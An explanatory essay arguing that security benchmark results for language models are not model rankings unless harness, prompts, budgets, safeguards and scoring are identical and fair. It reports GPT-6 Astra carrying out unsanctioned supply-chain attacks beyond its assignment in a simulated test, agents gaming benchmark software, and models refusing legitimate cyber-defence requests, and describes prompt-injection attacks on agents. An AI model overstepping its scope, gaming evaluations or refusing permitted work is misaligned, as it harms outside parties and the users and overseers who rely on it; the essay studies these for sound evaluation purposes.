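# Why security benchmark results are not a ranking of language models without a fair and identical protocol

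## What a ranking of models on a security benchmark claims

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Developers now connect these models to tools, so that a model's output can run a command, send an email or change a file. A security benchmark is a standard set of tests for models connected to tools. It measures either how well a model attacks computer systems or how well it withstands attack, usually as a percentage. These percentages matter commercially and politically. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes, for instance, that the developers of the Claude, Kimi and GLM models print results from one such benchmark in their system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Papers and websites gather the figures into leaderboards, which are published lists that order models or systems by score.

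Whether a leaderboard really ranks the models it lists depends on how each score was obtained.

### One run, from task to verdict

Cybench (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) is a benchmark of 40 tasks from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a secret string, the flag. One task, MOTP, is a small website that asks for a password, then several one-time codes. The site has two flaws. One of its files discloses the user name and password (both are "admin"), and another checks the codes so loosely that it accepts a true/false value in place of a code. The contestant gets a copy of the site's files with a dummy flag, and the real flag is only on the server.

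A run is one model's attempt at one task in one configuration, which includes every setting the evaluator can choose. The run starts with a prompt, a text that states the goal and lists the files. The model replies with more text, which in Cybench has five parts: a reflection on the last result, a plan, a thought, a log of earlier steps and an action, such as a command that prints a file. The model cannot carry out the action itself, so a second program finds the command in the reply, runs it on an isolated Linux machine and adds the output to the next prompt. This program keeps the first prompt and the last three exchanges and drops the rest. It stops the run after 15 rounds, or earlier if the model submits an answer. The evaluator then compares the answer with the flag and records a 1 if they match or a 0 if they don't.

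The second program is the harness, the software that surrounds a model, builds its context, runs its tool calls and decides when to retry or stop. Some sources call it a scaffold. *MedicalHarness* (2026) formally defines a harness as a triple of procedures, *h* = (*C*, *U*, *T*), where *C* builds what the model sees, *U* executes the action and collects the result, and *T* decides when to stop. An agent is then the pair (*m*, *h*) of a model and a harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also includes in the harness where the agent stores its working state and how it recovers from failures.

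An adapter often connects the harness to the model. This layer translates between the benchmark or harness and one particular model, including the formats of messages and tool calls. It is needed because providers use different formats. In OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls, for example, a tool description must mark every property as required, while Google's Gemini accepts only part of a common description standard, so the same tool may need two descriptions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*.

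Somebody chose each of these pieces. Zhang and colleagues ran eight models through the same harness and capped output at 2,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), but they raised the cap to 32,768 for OpenAI's o1-preview because it often returned an empty reply under the lower one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%), GPT-4o five (12.5%) and o1-preview four (10%). These models are long out of date, but results are still usually reported this way. Context, parsing, retries and stopping rules all affect the score, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out, but the score is published with only the model's name.

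### Attacking skill and resistance to attack

Like Cybench, CyberGym measures attacking skill, and it does so on real software. Its 1,507 tasks come from past vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. The agent gets a short description of a flaw and the source code from before the repair, typically more than a thousand files, and has to write a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. To pass, the input must crash the unrepaired program but not the repaired one, which ties the crash to that flaw. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers 920 vulnerabilities and also requires the agent to find the flaw first and repair it afterwards.

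*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in data that an agent reads. The attack can work because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The benchmark gives agents 97 ordinary jobs, such as counting the day's appointments, in simulated applications for office work, banking, travel booking and team chat. A planted instruction might tell the agent to email a security code to an outside address. Pairing jobs with attacker goals gave 629 test cases. After each run, a program inspects the state of the simulated applications to check whether the agent sent the email.

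Both kinds of benchmark can report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but a high rate is good on one kind and bad on the other. On Cybench and CyberGym, the model is the attacker, so a high rate means skill. On AgentDojo, the model is the target and the rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's instruction, so a low rate is better.

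A low attack success rate on a resistance benchmark can still mislead. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Their explanation is that weaker models often fall for the injection but then fail at the attacker's task. An attack that fails only for this reason reflects the model's lack of capability and shows no resistance. *Harness Matters* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, lists mistaking such failures for defences as one of three main threats to valid measurement.

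Studies also differ in what they count as an "attempt". Many count attacker goals rather than individual tries, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, and some count a goal as met if any one of several hundred tries succeeded.

### A leaderboard with two rows

Take a hypothetical benchmark of resistance with two entries.

| Rank | Model | Attack success rate |
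|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model A | 24% |
| 2 | Model B | 30% |

On a benchmark of attacking skill the same figures would put B on top. Here, the table reports that attacks succeeded in 24% of the cases with A and in 30% with B. Chouldechova and colleagues call a statement of that sort descriptive, and nobody need dispute it. Readers rarely stop there. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, describes ranks as shortcuts for choosing a model, and a buyer who uses this table as a shortcut infers a good deal more:

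- A second test would put the two in the same order.
- A would also do better against attacks, and on jobs, that the benchmark does not contain.
- A withstood the attacks that failed, and did not merely bungle them.
- The six points come from the models, so a product that now runs on B would be safer with A in its place.
- A is the safer model.

None of this appears in the table. The first two items generalise from a sample, and the last is a value judgement that rests on all the others. The fourth turns a list of results into a ranking of *models*, because it attributes differences in results to the model, which is only one component of the tested agent.

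### The argument in three premises

The case against printing such a list as a ranking of models runs as follows.

1. A ranking of models credits differences in score to the models.
2. That credit is earned only if everything else that moves the score is equal, or its effect is known.
3. In most published security results, everything else is neither equal nor of known effect.

It follows that evaluators may report these results but should not present them as a ranking of models.

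The first premise states what readers learn from an ordered list of model names. The strongest objection is that some lists openly rank whole systems, including the harness. Zhu and colleagues consider this a perfectly good contest, much as a Formula 1 lap time compares cars and drivers without isolating the engine.

The second premise rests on the logic of a controlled experiment. Zhu and colleagues hold that an evaluator comparing models must fix or match the prompts, memory, tools, budget and scoring, or measure their influence and adjust for it. Huang wants several harnesses per model and several models per harness before anyone makes a claim about the model alone; otherwise, the score describes the configuration. CyberGym shows how much one setting can change a score. On a subset of 300 tasks, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal and then with high reasoning effort, a setting that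 governs how much text the model may produce for itself before it answers. With the same model and harness, the success rate rose from 7.7% to 22.0%, which put GPT-5 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. That increase is more than twice the gap between A and B.

One objection to this premise is that the other influences may be small or may cancel out. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 in four different harnesses, its overall success rates were similar.

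The third premise is a factual claim about how evaluators work, and its "most" is a judgement from cases, not a census of published results. In ExploitGym, a recent case, agents must turn a known crash into a full takeover of the program. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a survey of such tests, reports that seven models were run in the harnesses recommended for them: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Claude Mythos succeeded on 157 of 898 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120. That 37-task gap is between two pairs of model and harness, and the totals alone don't show how much of it comes from the models and how much from the harnesses. The setup also differed between models in AgentDojo's first results, though by less. Two of the Claude models received an additional prompt that their developer recommends, and Llama 3 70B, which had no built-in format for tool calls, received a prompt that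 supplied one.

Comparing scores from separate papers is even less reliable. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) collects reported scores from many benchmarks but does not treat them as a direct ranking of models, because the original papers used different agents, tools, prompts, time limits, budgets and evaluators. The objection to the third premise is that some tests are controlled. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on Cybench with the same harness.

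### Why security makes the problem sharper

The argument so far applies equally to programming and mathematics benchmarks, but security adds an opponent who, unlike a programming task, responds to the model. An attacker whose first injection fails will write another. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops one specific attack and little else, so they designed AgentDojo to let researchers add new attacks.

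Later work on the same benchmark shows how much the choice of attack matters. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked one small open model, Qwen3-4B, with two automated methods. The first, which adjusts the injected text token by token using the model's gradients, succeeded in 24.1% of cases. The second, which has another language model write and refine the injection in plain language, succeeded in 45.2%. A buyer can therefore learn little from a model's attack success rate without knowing which attack was used and how much effort went into it.

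The targets also change. Vendors fix old vulnerabilities, write-ups of them enter the training data of new models, and other classes of flaw take their place. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) argues that a test built on last year's vulnerabilities measures familiarity with those problems.

Rare failures also matter more in security than in most fields, because an attacker who can retry needs only one success. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. Hofer and colleagues measured an attack success rate of about 5% against GPT-5, which rose to 30% when they counted an attack as successful if any of four independent attempts worked.

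An average can therefore hide the difference that matters most to a defender. Suppose one model always complies with 5% of attacker goals and never with the rest, while another complies 5% of the time on every goal. Both score 5% on a single try, but after twenty tries per goal, the attacker has achieved 5% of the goals against the first model and 64% against the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar difference when they varied how randomly a Llama 2 model picks its words. Over most of the range, the single-try rate stayed near 20%, while the share of goals met at least once in 49 tries kept rising.

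Finally, an agent that is good at finding flaws in software may find one in the benchmark's own software and get the score without solving the task. Abdelnabi and colleagues stress that this makes cheating and competence hard to tell apart.

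## Differences in settings: prompts, budgets, safeguards and scoring rules

After choosing the tasks and models, an evaluator has to decide how to word the prompt, how long a run may last, whether the provider's safety filters stay on and what counts as success. Making the same choices for every model makes the protocol identical but not necessarily fair, because a shared setting may suit one model better than another.

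### The fragility grid

The most systematic evidence comes from outside security. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions from four standard benchmarks and changed only the configuration. The models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters and came from four families. Three settings varied:

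- The four answer options appeared in six different orders.
- The prompt took one of several formats, for example with letters or with digits as labels for the options.
- The evaluator read the answer in one of two ways. In generation scoring, the model writes a reply and a program extracts the answer. In likelihood scoring, the program computes how probable the model finds each option and takes the most probable one, adjusted for length.

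Combining four formats with six orders gives 24 configurations with generation scoring, and two more with likelihood scoring bring the total to 26. All of them occur in published evaluations, and Parupudi designed none to cause errors. The models always picked the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so random word choice cannot explain any difference.

Gemma4-31b's score ranged from 31% to 89% across configurations. Four of the 12 models came first in at least one configuration. Gemma4-31b won 16 configurations by a median of 181.5 questions, and qwen3-14b won eight by a median of 98.5. With the same question wording, changing the option labels from letters to digits changed the winner from gemma4-31b to qwen3-14b under all six option orders. The other two winners each came first in one likelihood configuration, with leads of one and three questions. One of them, mixtral-8x7b, came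 eleventh in the reference configuration that Parupudi used as the standard leaderboard.

The study found that the gaps between neighbours on that leaderboard came mostly from config-fragile questions, which a model gets right in some configurations and wrong in others. Ten of the 11 neighbouring pairs had a gap, and these questions accounted for 95.7% of it on average. On the questions where neither model's results changed across configurations, five pairs had identical results and four differed on a single question. In the remaining two pairs, each model got the same number of questions right that the other got wrong, so there was no net difference.

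The 95.7% is less striking than it sounds, because most questions are fragile when each has 26 chances to flip. Only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions were stable for both models in a pair, and Parupudi concedes that a tie on so few does not prove the models equal. The change of winner between letters and digits is stronger evidence, because the margins are large and it does not depend on the few stable questions.

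Much of the overall effect also comes from the scoring method. On average, the models answered 60% of questions correctly under every option order and 40% under every prompt format, but only 31% under both ways of reading the answer. That last figure depends on two likelihood configurations, which readers who think likelihood scoring unsuitable for chat models would discard. Likelihood scoring also has no direct counterpart in security tests of agents, which act through commands and tool calls. The grid contains no proprietary frontier models, agents or security tasks, and Parupudi does not claim that effects of this size carry over to frontier models. The results do establish that two configurations can produce different winners, even when each is applied identically to every model.

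### Prompt wording

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) shows how unevenly a shared prompt can work. The paper introduces Security Arena, a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks and another defends. The attacker controls one piece of text in the defender's task, such as a vendor's questionnaire answer or an author's reply to peer reviewers, and tries to make the defender break a rule. In one experiment, the researchers added a paragraph to the defender's prompt telling it to trust the main part of its input over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270.

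All three defenders received the same paragraph, but it helped Gemini 2.5 Pro far more than the others. Successful attacks fell from 58 of 90 to 27 for Gemini, from 28 to 24 for GPT-5.4, and from 24 to 19 for Claude Opus 4.6. The order stayed the same, but the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 shrank from 33 percentage points to 3. The paragraph worked best against attacks that invoke a fabricated authority, which had previously succeeded only against Gemini. It made no difference in a scenario about leaking another user's password, where Opus was the weakest.

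Individual words in a prompt also affect results. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Overall refusal rates ranged from 6.6% to 19.5% across three models. A benchmark's vocabulary therefore affects how many tasks a model attempts, and a prompt full of attack terms may lower a cautious model's score more than a compliant one's.

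### Time, attempts and attacker turns

Besides reasoning effort, which nearly tripled GPT-5's success rate on part of CyberGym, evaluators also set time limits. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target in every completed run. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. The two models tie on success rate, but under a 24-hour limit, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs would have counted as failures and at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's as successes.

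The number of attempts can also change which model ranks first. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on finding and repairing flaws in real software, with four attempts of up to an hour on each of 250 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2% of single attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 57.6%. When one success in four attempts is enough, DeepSeek leads by 73.6% to 72.8%, a difference of two tasks. DeepSeek gained more from retries because it had mixed results on 92 tasks, compared with 44 for GPT-6 Astra, which passed all four attempts on 138. The appropriate measure depends on whether the user can check several candidate repairs and keep one that works.

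On a resistance benchmark, the corresponding budget is the attacker's. In Security Arena, an attack lasts up to 15 rounds. The attacker sees its earlier attempts and the defender's replies, while the defender starts each round without that history. Jain and colleagues ran every pairing of three attacking and three defending models five times on each scenario, for a total of 945 battles, or 315 per defender. They then scored the saved battles as if each had stopped earlier.

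| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A test that stopped after the first round would have made all three models look almost immune. Gemini has the highest attack success rate at every cutoff. Opus does slightly worse than GPT-5.4 after three, five and ten rounds and slightly better after 15. The difference at 15 rounds is only five battles, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.573), so the table doesn't establish a true rank reversal or justify ranking either model above the other. Success rates were still rising at round 15, where the researchers capped the test to limit computing costs.

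The number of rounds does not fully describe the attacker's budget either. In a smaller experiment with 15 attempts on both sides, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 battles, and attackers that couldn't won none. Letting the defender remember the conversation cut successful attacks from 31 of 54 to 17 of 54. The choice of attacking model also matters. Against the Opus defender, Opus won 15 of 105 battles as the attacker, and GPT-5.4 won three. These settings matter as much as the number of rounds, so an evaluator who reports only "15 rounds" has described the protocol incompletely.

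### Safeguards on or off

Providers rarely offer a powerful model without protection. OpenAI describes refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content) and later detection of abuse. An evaluator with ordinary access tests the model together with all the layers that act during a run. AISI, as a trusted partner of the developers, can have the cyber classifiers switched off to measure what a model can do, and it acknowledges that the public does not get the models in this form.

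*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI placed models in security exercises where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be reachable by accident, then counted how often a model went beyond its assignment and attacked an outside software project. Everything, including the internet, was simulated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

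The comparison between Astra and Sol is sound on the main settings, because Souly and colleagues ran all evaluations without cyber safeguards and, unless they noted otherwise, at maximum reasoning effort. They tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios, so its result of zero is weaker evidence. Three features of the shared protocol still complicate the comparison.

The researchers generated 100 scenarios and picked out the ten in which Astra had most often gone out of bounds during early tests. They used both these ten and the other 90 for their main results. Selecting scenarios because one model often went out of bounds in them tends to raise that model's rate more than another's, so the ten are a poor basis for comparing Astra with Sol.

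The simulated user also answered every question from a model with the same automated message, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. In the ten selected scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and treated the automated message as permission in 44%. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission, so only Astra received the message in answer to such a request, even though the reply was the same for every model.

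Some runs used up their budget partway through the attack, so longer runs could have produced higher rates. Souly and colleagues treat the reported rates as lower bounds, but more time might not raise them all equally.

The rate of unsanctioned actions is highly sensitive to the instructions. When the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" in the ten selected scenarios, the share of runs with unsanctioned actions against outside targets fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. This does not make Astra's behaviour harmless, and the difference between 29.2% and 6.3% is large.

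The result also does not show which model is safer as sold. Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, and the two models have different safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests with prompts designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests and Sol refused 59%. These tests measure refusal of harmful user requests, which is not what AISI measured, so they cannot be used to correct the AISI figures. They do show why the comparison could come out differently with safeguards on.

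### Refusals, blocked requests and the definition of success

Evaluators differ in how they score a run that a filter stops. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count a request that the provider declines as a failure. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which uses Cybench, does the same but reports the refusal rate separately. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of agents on biosecurity tasks, excludes refused runs from the pass rate.

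The way a benchmark scores refusals can change which model ranks first. If a model answers a share *a* of the tasks and solves a share *s* of those, it scores *a* × *s* when refusals count as failures and *s* when they are excluded. A model that answers 70% of the tasks and solves 60% of those therefore scores 42% under the first rule and 60% under the second. A model that answers every task and solves half of them scores 50% under both, so it ranks higher under the first rule and lower under the second. Counting refusals as failures measures what a user of the service would get. Excluding them comes closer to measuring the model's skill, although the tasks that pass a filter may be easier or harder than the rest.

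An extreme case comes from *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories. The provider's content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, and the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that produced an answer. Its average would be at most 2.3% if missing answers counted as zero and above 90% if they were excluded, though the 14 answers are too small and too oddly selected a sample for the higher figure to mean much.

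When a filter blocks a run, it lowers the model's score on a benchmark of attacking skill but raises it on a benchmark of resistance to attack. A strict filter can therefore make a model look both less skilled and more robust without any change to the model.

Refusals are also easy to miscount. The first draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), a study of 400 simulated break-ins, gave Claude a refusal rate of 42%. The published version withdraws the figure because the supposed refusals were capacity failures at the provider. No refusals remained after this correction and one reminder to the model that the test was authorised.

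Sometimes the rule for counting refusals makes no difference to the ranking. The best evidence for this is *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests the safety of agents for businesses. It scored every model with blocked runs included and again with them removed, and no model changed rank. Blocks were rare, with two for Claude Opus 5.5 and four for Claude Sonnet 5.5. This suggests that the choice of rule is harmless only when blocked runs are few compared with the gaps between models.

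The definition of success affects the results even when no filter intervenes. The main rule in Security Arena checks specific parts of the defender's output. Jain and colleagues also applied a broader rule that searches the whole output for protected information, including quotations and refusals. Under the broader rule, successful attacks rose from 25 to 48 of 315 against Opus, from 30 to 34 against GPT-5.4 and from 53 to 70 against Gemini. Opus has the lowest rate under the main rule and GPT-5.4 has the lowest under the broader one, but the gap between the two models could be due to chance in both cases.

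Both rules are defensible. The broader one counts cases where a defender repeats a secret the attacker already knew, which may break an instruction without revealing anything. The main one can miss real leaks. In one scenario, a filter meant to ignore refusals also discards some disclosures because a word in the protected email address triggers it. An earlier abstract by Jain and colleagues gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% across the three defenders, while the current version gives 7.9% to 16.8%.

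### One name, two tested objects

Evaluators usually reach a model through its API, an interface for other programs, while most people use a website chatbot that often has the same name. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares the two routes for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, using nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery. The team sent identical questions through both routes within seconds of each other, repeated each question five times and opened a new chat for each one.

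Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than through the chatbot. The order of the systems often changed too, with a mean rank correlation of 0.52 between the two, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. On a benchmark of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost 90.8% to 93.9% through the chatbot. Large differences between systems appeared in both sets of results, but small ones mostly didn't. The correlation was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from 12% to 63%, compared with 0.11 on MMLU, a general knowledge test where all the scores lay between about 92% and 96%.

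Wang, Baumann and colleagues tried to close the gap between the chatbots and the API by giving the API models publicly circulated versions of the hidden instructions that providers give their chatbots. The average size of the gap, ignoring its direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing how randomly the models choose words had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing reasoning effort had a significant effect in only one case.

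The researchers could not verify that the same underlying model answered on both routes, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. That possibility is also a problem for a reader who has only the model's name. The audit included no security tasks, so its figures should not be applied to them. However, a security test would be expected to trigger filters and hidden instructions.

A single API name can also cover two models. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents in restricted environments, recorded which model answered each request addressed to Claude Fable 5. The provider's safeguards sent 29.9% of the requests to a fallback model, and 27.6% of the 801 runs contained at least one of its answers. The Fable 5 score therefore reflects a mixture of the two models, which readers can know only because the benchmark published the fallback share.

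### Disclosing the settings

Evaluators can help readers judge results for themselves by publishing their settings. Parupudi and Wang, Baumann and colleagues both ask for fuller disclosure. A reader who knows that AISI switched the classifiers off will not mistake 29.2% for the rate in the released product.

How much disclosure helps depends on when a setting takes effect. The definition of success, the treatment of refusals and a cutoff earlier than the one used can all be applied after the run. If the evaluator publishes complete records, anyone can recompute the scores under another rule. Jain and colleagues did this to obtain their results for shorter attacks, and *DEPUTYBENCH* did it for its second set of scores. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues have released the records for 100 of their 250 tasks, so outsiders can examine blocked attempts only on those 100.

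Other settings change the run itself, so describing them does not replace another test. The record of a run with the classifiers off cannot be used to determine what the agent would have done after a blocked request, and the record of a 15-round attack cannot be used to determine what would have happened in round 16. Jain and colleagues point out that the two groups of settings are not always distinct, because a different success rule applied during a battle would change when the battle stops and what the attacker learns from it.

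Even complete results may not determine how models rank. Parupudi published all 26 configurations and every model's result on every question, but these do not establish whether gemma4-31b or qwen3-14b is better. Someone who knows how they will use a model can pick the configuration closest to that use. A general leaderboard has readers with many different uses, and no single configuration suits all of them.

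## The harness: how much of a score belongs to the software around the model

Changing the harness alters many things at once, whereas evaluators can change a prompt, a time limit or a safety filter separately. CyberGym found that GPT-4.1 had similar overall success rates in four harnesses, suggesting that the choice of harness matters little, but other studies have found gaps of more than 30 points. The results differ partly because a harness can affect scores in two different ways.

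### Main effects and interaction

Suppose attacks succeed in 24% of cases with Model A and 30% with Model B in harness X. In harness Y, the figures are 34% and 40%. Both models do ten points worse in Y, and A keeps its six-point lead. The ten-point difference is the main effect of the harness, meaning the average difference it makes across the models.

Now suppose that Y gives 36% for A and 28% for B. Y is much worse than X for A and slightly better for B, so the order reverses. You can't predict this from the averages for A, B, X and Y, because it comes from particular pairings, an effect statisticians call an interaction.

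If *B*(*m*, *h*) is the score of model *m* in harness *h*, every score can be written as a sum:

*B*(*m*, *h*) = μ + *a*(*m*) + *b*(*h*) + *c*(*m*, *h*)

Here μ is the average of all scores, *a*(*m*) is the distance of the model's own average from μ, *b*(*h*) is the same for the harness, and *c*(*m*, *h*) is whatever remains. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* splits the variance of the scores, their average squared distance from the mean, in the same way:

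Var(*B*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) + Var(*c*)

The three terms are the shares due to the model, the harness and the interaction between them. The split is exact if every model runs in every harness and all pairings count equally. The interaction term also includes random variation unless repeated runs make it possible to separate the two.

A harness main effect shifts every model's score by the same amount, so it can distort a ranking only if the models ran in different harnesses, as in ExploitGym. An interaction means that a harness helps some models more than others, so it can change their order even when they all run in the same harness. A ranking from a single harness may therefore hold only for that harness.

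### The thesis that the harness often outweighs the model

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a position paper, argues that on long tasks, and among models of comparable ability, the harness often accounts for at least as much of the variance in scores as the model. It calls this the Binding Constraint Thesis. The paper reasons that a model carries over from one step to the next only what the harness puts into the next prompt, and can detect a failed command only if the harness includes the failure. Over a long task, the harness therefore determines whether an error gets corrected or grows. A better model makes fewer errors but does not change how the harness handles them.

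The thesis covers only tasks that need several rounds of tool use and error recovery, and only models comparable enough in ability that none wins regardless of the harness. The paper says an experiment within these limits would refute the thesis if it varied both the model and the harness and found more variance across models than across harnesses. This test is weaker than it sounds, because a defender could dismiss almost any contrary result by saying the models were not comparable. The paper concedes that "comparable" has no firm definition and that its own choice of models relied on a leaderboard, which may itself mix harnesses.

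On public leaderboards for SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair real software projects, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to Claude Code. Public harnesses differ in many ways, so these comparisons do not identify which difference caused the gain.

The paper therefore adds an experiment with three models and three purpose-built harnesses. The minimal harness keeps the whole history and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness compresses the history and retries failed calls. The full harness also checks the model's work and can return to an earlier state. Each combination of model and harness attempted the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, twice. The table gives the average percentage solved.

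| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model comes first in one harness. The paper reports that variance across harnesses is 7.8 times variance across models, but both figures include the interaction. The three-way split, calculated from the published scores and rounded, attributes about 88% of the variance to the harness, 3% to the model and 10% to the interaction. Because the interaction is about three times as large as the model's main effect, it easily reverses the order of the models.

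The design favours this result, because the researchers built the harnesses to differ in quality and picked models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard. Most gaps between models in the same harness are three points or less on 100 tasks, so some of the reversals may be chance. The tasks are not especially long either, since 91 of the 100 are rated in SWE-bench as less than an hour's work for a person. The paper does not claim that the ratio of 7.8 is universal. The experiment shows that a harness can matter far more than the choice among similar models, but it does not show how often this happens.

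### Seven models, six harnesses and 505 attacks

For security, the most detailed evidence comes from *Harness Matters* and its test framework, WebTrap Farm, which contains 505 attack tasks for web-browsing agents. In 160 tasks, the user asks for something harmful, such as posting a biased statement on a forum. In another 158, a web page contains a planted instruction. The other 187 use deceptive design, such as a fake pop-up or an unnecessary form field for a credit-card number.

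Each attack has a harmless counterpart that requires the same operation. If the attack tries to lure the agent into downloading a suspicious file, the harmless version removes the lure and simply asks the agent to download the file. An attack that fails counts as a defence only if the agent completes the harmless version. If the agent fails at both, the researchers record a capability failure and drop the case. The defence rate is then

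defence rate = defences / (defences + successful attacks)

and the attack success rate is the remainder up to 100%.

The six harnesses differ considerably. Some pass the page to the model as text and others as screenshots. Some forward the user's request unchanged, while others first have a language model interpret it. Some use a single planner and others divide the work among several roles. Browser Use appears in both a text and a vision version. The researchers ran each harness in its recommended configuration with seven models. The models are not the newest: the line-up includes GPT-4o, and its latest Claude model is Opus 4.5. These are the defence rates in percent:

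| Model | SeeAct | Browser Use (text) | Browser Use (vision) | Agent-E | Skyvern 1.0 | Skyvern 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.95 | 73.17 | 74.89 | 75.19 | 91.55 | 77.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.96 | 68.08 | 67.93 | 76.21 | 84.86 | 70.48 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.32 | 73.16 | 68.08 | 84.09 | 84.53 | 65.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.36 | 67.61 | 67.55 | 80.42 | 82.18 | 54.93 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.58 | 60.84 | 58.81 | 82.16 | 74.88 | 50.72 |
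| GPT-4o | 57.45 | 60.90 | 64.46 | 83.79 | 61.94 | 42.89 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 41.16 | 60.35 | 59.78 | 76.13 | 69.19 | 45.12 |

Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest defence rate of the seven models under Skyvern 1.0, at 91.55%, and the lowest under Agent-E, at 75.19%. GPT-4o has the lowest rate under Skyvern 1.0 and the second highest under Agent-E. Its rate is 41 points lower under Skyvern 2.0 than under Agent-E.

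The researchers also fitted a regression that uses the harness, the model, the interaction between them and the type of attack to predict whether an agent resisted, allowing for differences in task difficulty. Harness, model and interaction all had significant effects, each with a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁵, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. But a p-value does not measure the size of an effect, and with 505 tasks in each of 42 pairings, even a modest effect can produce a tiny p-value. The effect sizes have to be read from the table.

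### The decomposition worked by hand

Four cells show the crossing most clearly.

| | Agent-E | Skyvern 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.19 | 91.55 | 83.37 |
| GPT-4o | 83.79 | 61.94 | 72.87 |
| Average | 79.49 | 76.75 | 78.12 |

Each model's average is 5.25 points from the overall average of 78.12, so the model variance is 5.25², or 27.6. Each harness's average is only 1.37 points from it, so the harness variance is 1.9. The interaction is the difference between a score and the one predicted from these averages. For Opus under Agent-E, the predicted score is 78.12 + 5.25 + 1.37 = 84.74, and the actual score is 75.19, which is 9.55 points lower. In a two-by-two table, the other three scores are also 9.55 points above or below their predicted values, so the interaction variance is 9.55², or 91.2.

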